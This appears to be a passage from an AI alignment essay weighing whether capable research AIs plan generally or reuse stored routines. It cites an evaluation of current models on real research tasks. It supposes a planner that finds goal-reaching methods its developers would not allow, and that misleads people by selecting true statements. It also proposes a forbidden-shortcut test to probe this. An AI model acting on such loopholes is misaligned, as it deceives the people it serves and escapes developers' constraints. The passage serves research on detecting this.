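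*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the key findings.

These findings bear on the third step of the argument, that a successful researcher must work out new strategies when the old ones fail. A system that settles for its first attempt does little of this. But Gillen and Barnett's argument is about systems that succeed at hard research, so the failure of current models does not refute it. They could reply that the models fail because they lack the general planning such research requires.

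The contrast with mathematics fits MacDermott's view somewhat better, since it suggests that a system can plan well in one field and poorly in another. A simpler explanation is that a proof checker rejects a bad first attempt, while nothing automatically rejects a mediocre research idea. A planner that couldn't tell good ideas from mediocre ones would also stop at its first idea. This can't explain everything, because the models in Owen and Bye's test could run experiments to see how well their ideas worked. An investigator could give models the same research task with and without a quick, reliable score. If the score led them to drop weak ideas and look for better ones, they would have lacked judgement, not the ability to plan.

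### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters most for settings that training did not cover. A system that relies on stored routines should fail there, or repeat its usual behaviour whether or not it makes sense. A general planner may still find a way to reach its goal, including one that its developers never considered and would not have allowed.

Gillen and Barnett accept that training could constrain how a planner pursues its goal, but they worry that simple constraints leave loopholes. A system that isn't allowed to make false statements, for example, can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make. A memoriser would use such a loophole only if it resembled something in its training, whereas a planner might find it by searching for ways to achieve its goal.

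MacDermott's picture allows for a system between these two, which plans skilfully within research but never considers means outside it. In ordinary use, it would look the same as a system that considers such means and rejects them. To tell them apart, an investigator could put an obstacle in the system's way, along with a harmless but forbidden shortcut unlike any in its training. If the system doesn't take the shortcut, its written reasoning or internal activity may show whether it considered doing so. This matters when developers make the system more capable, because a system that had never thought of the shortcut might start to, while one that had rejected it would already have some reason not to take it.
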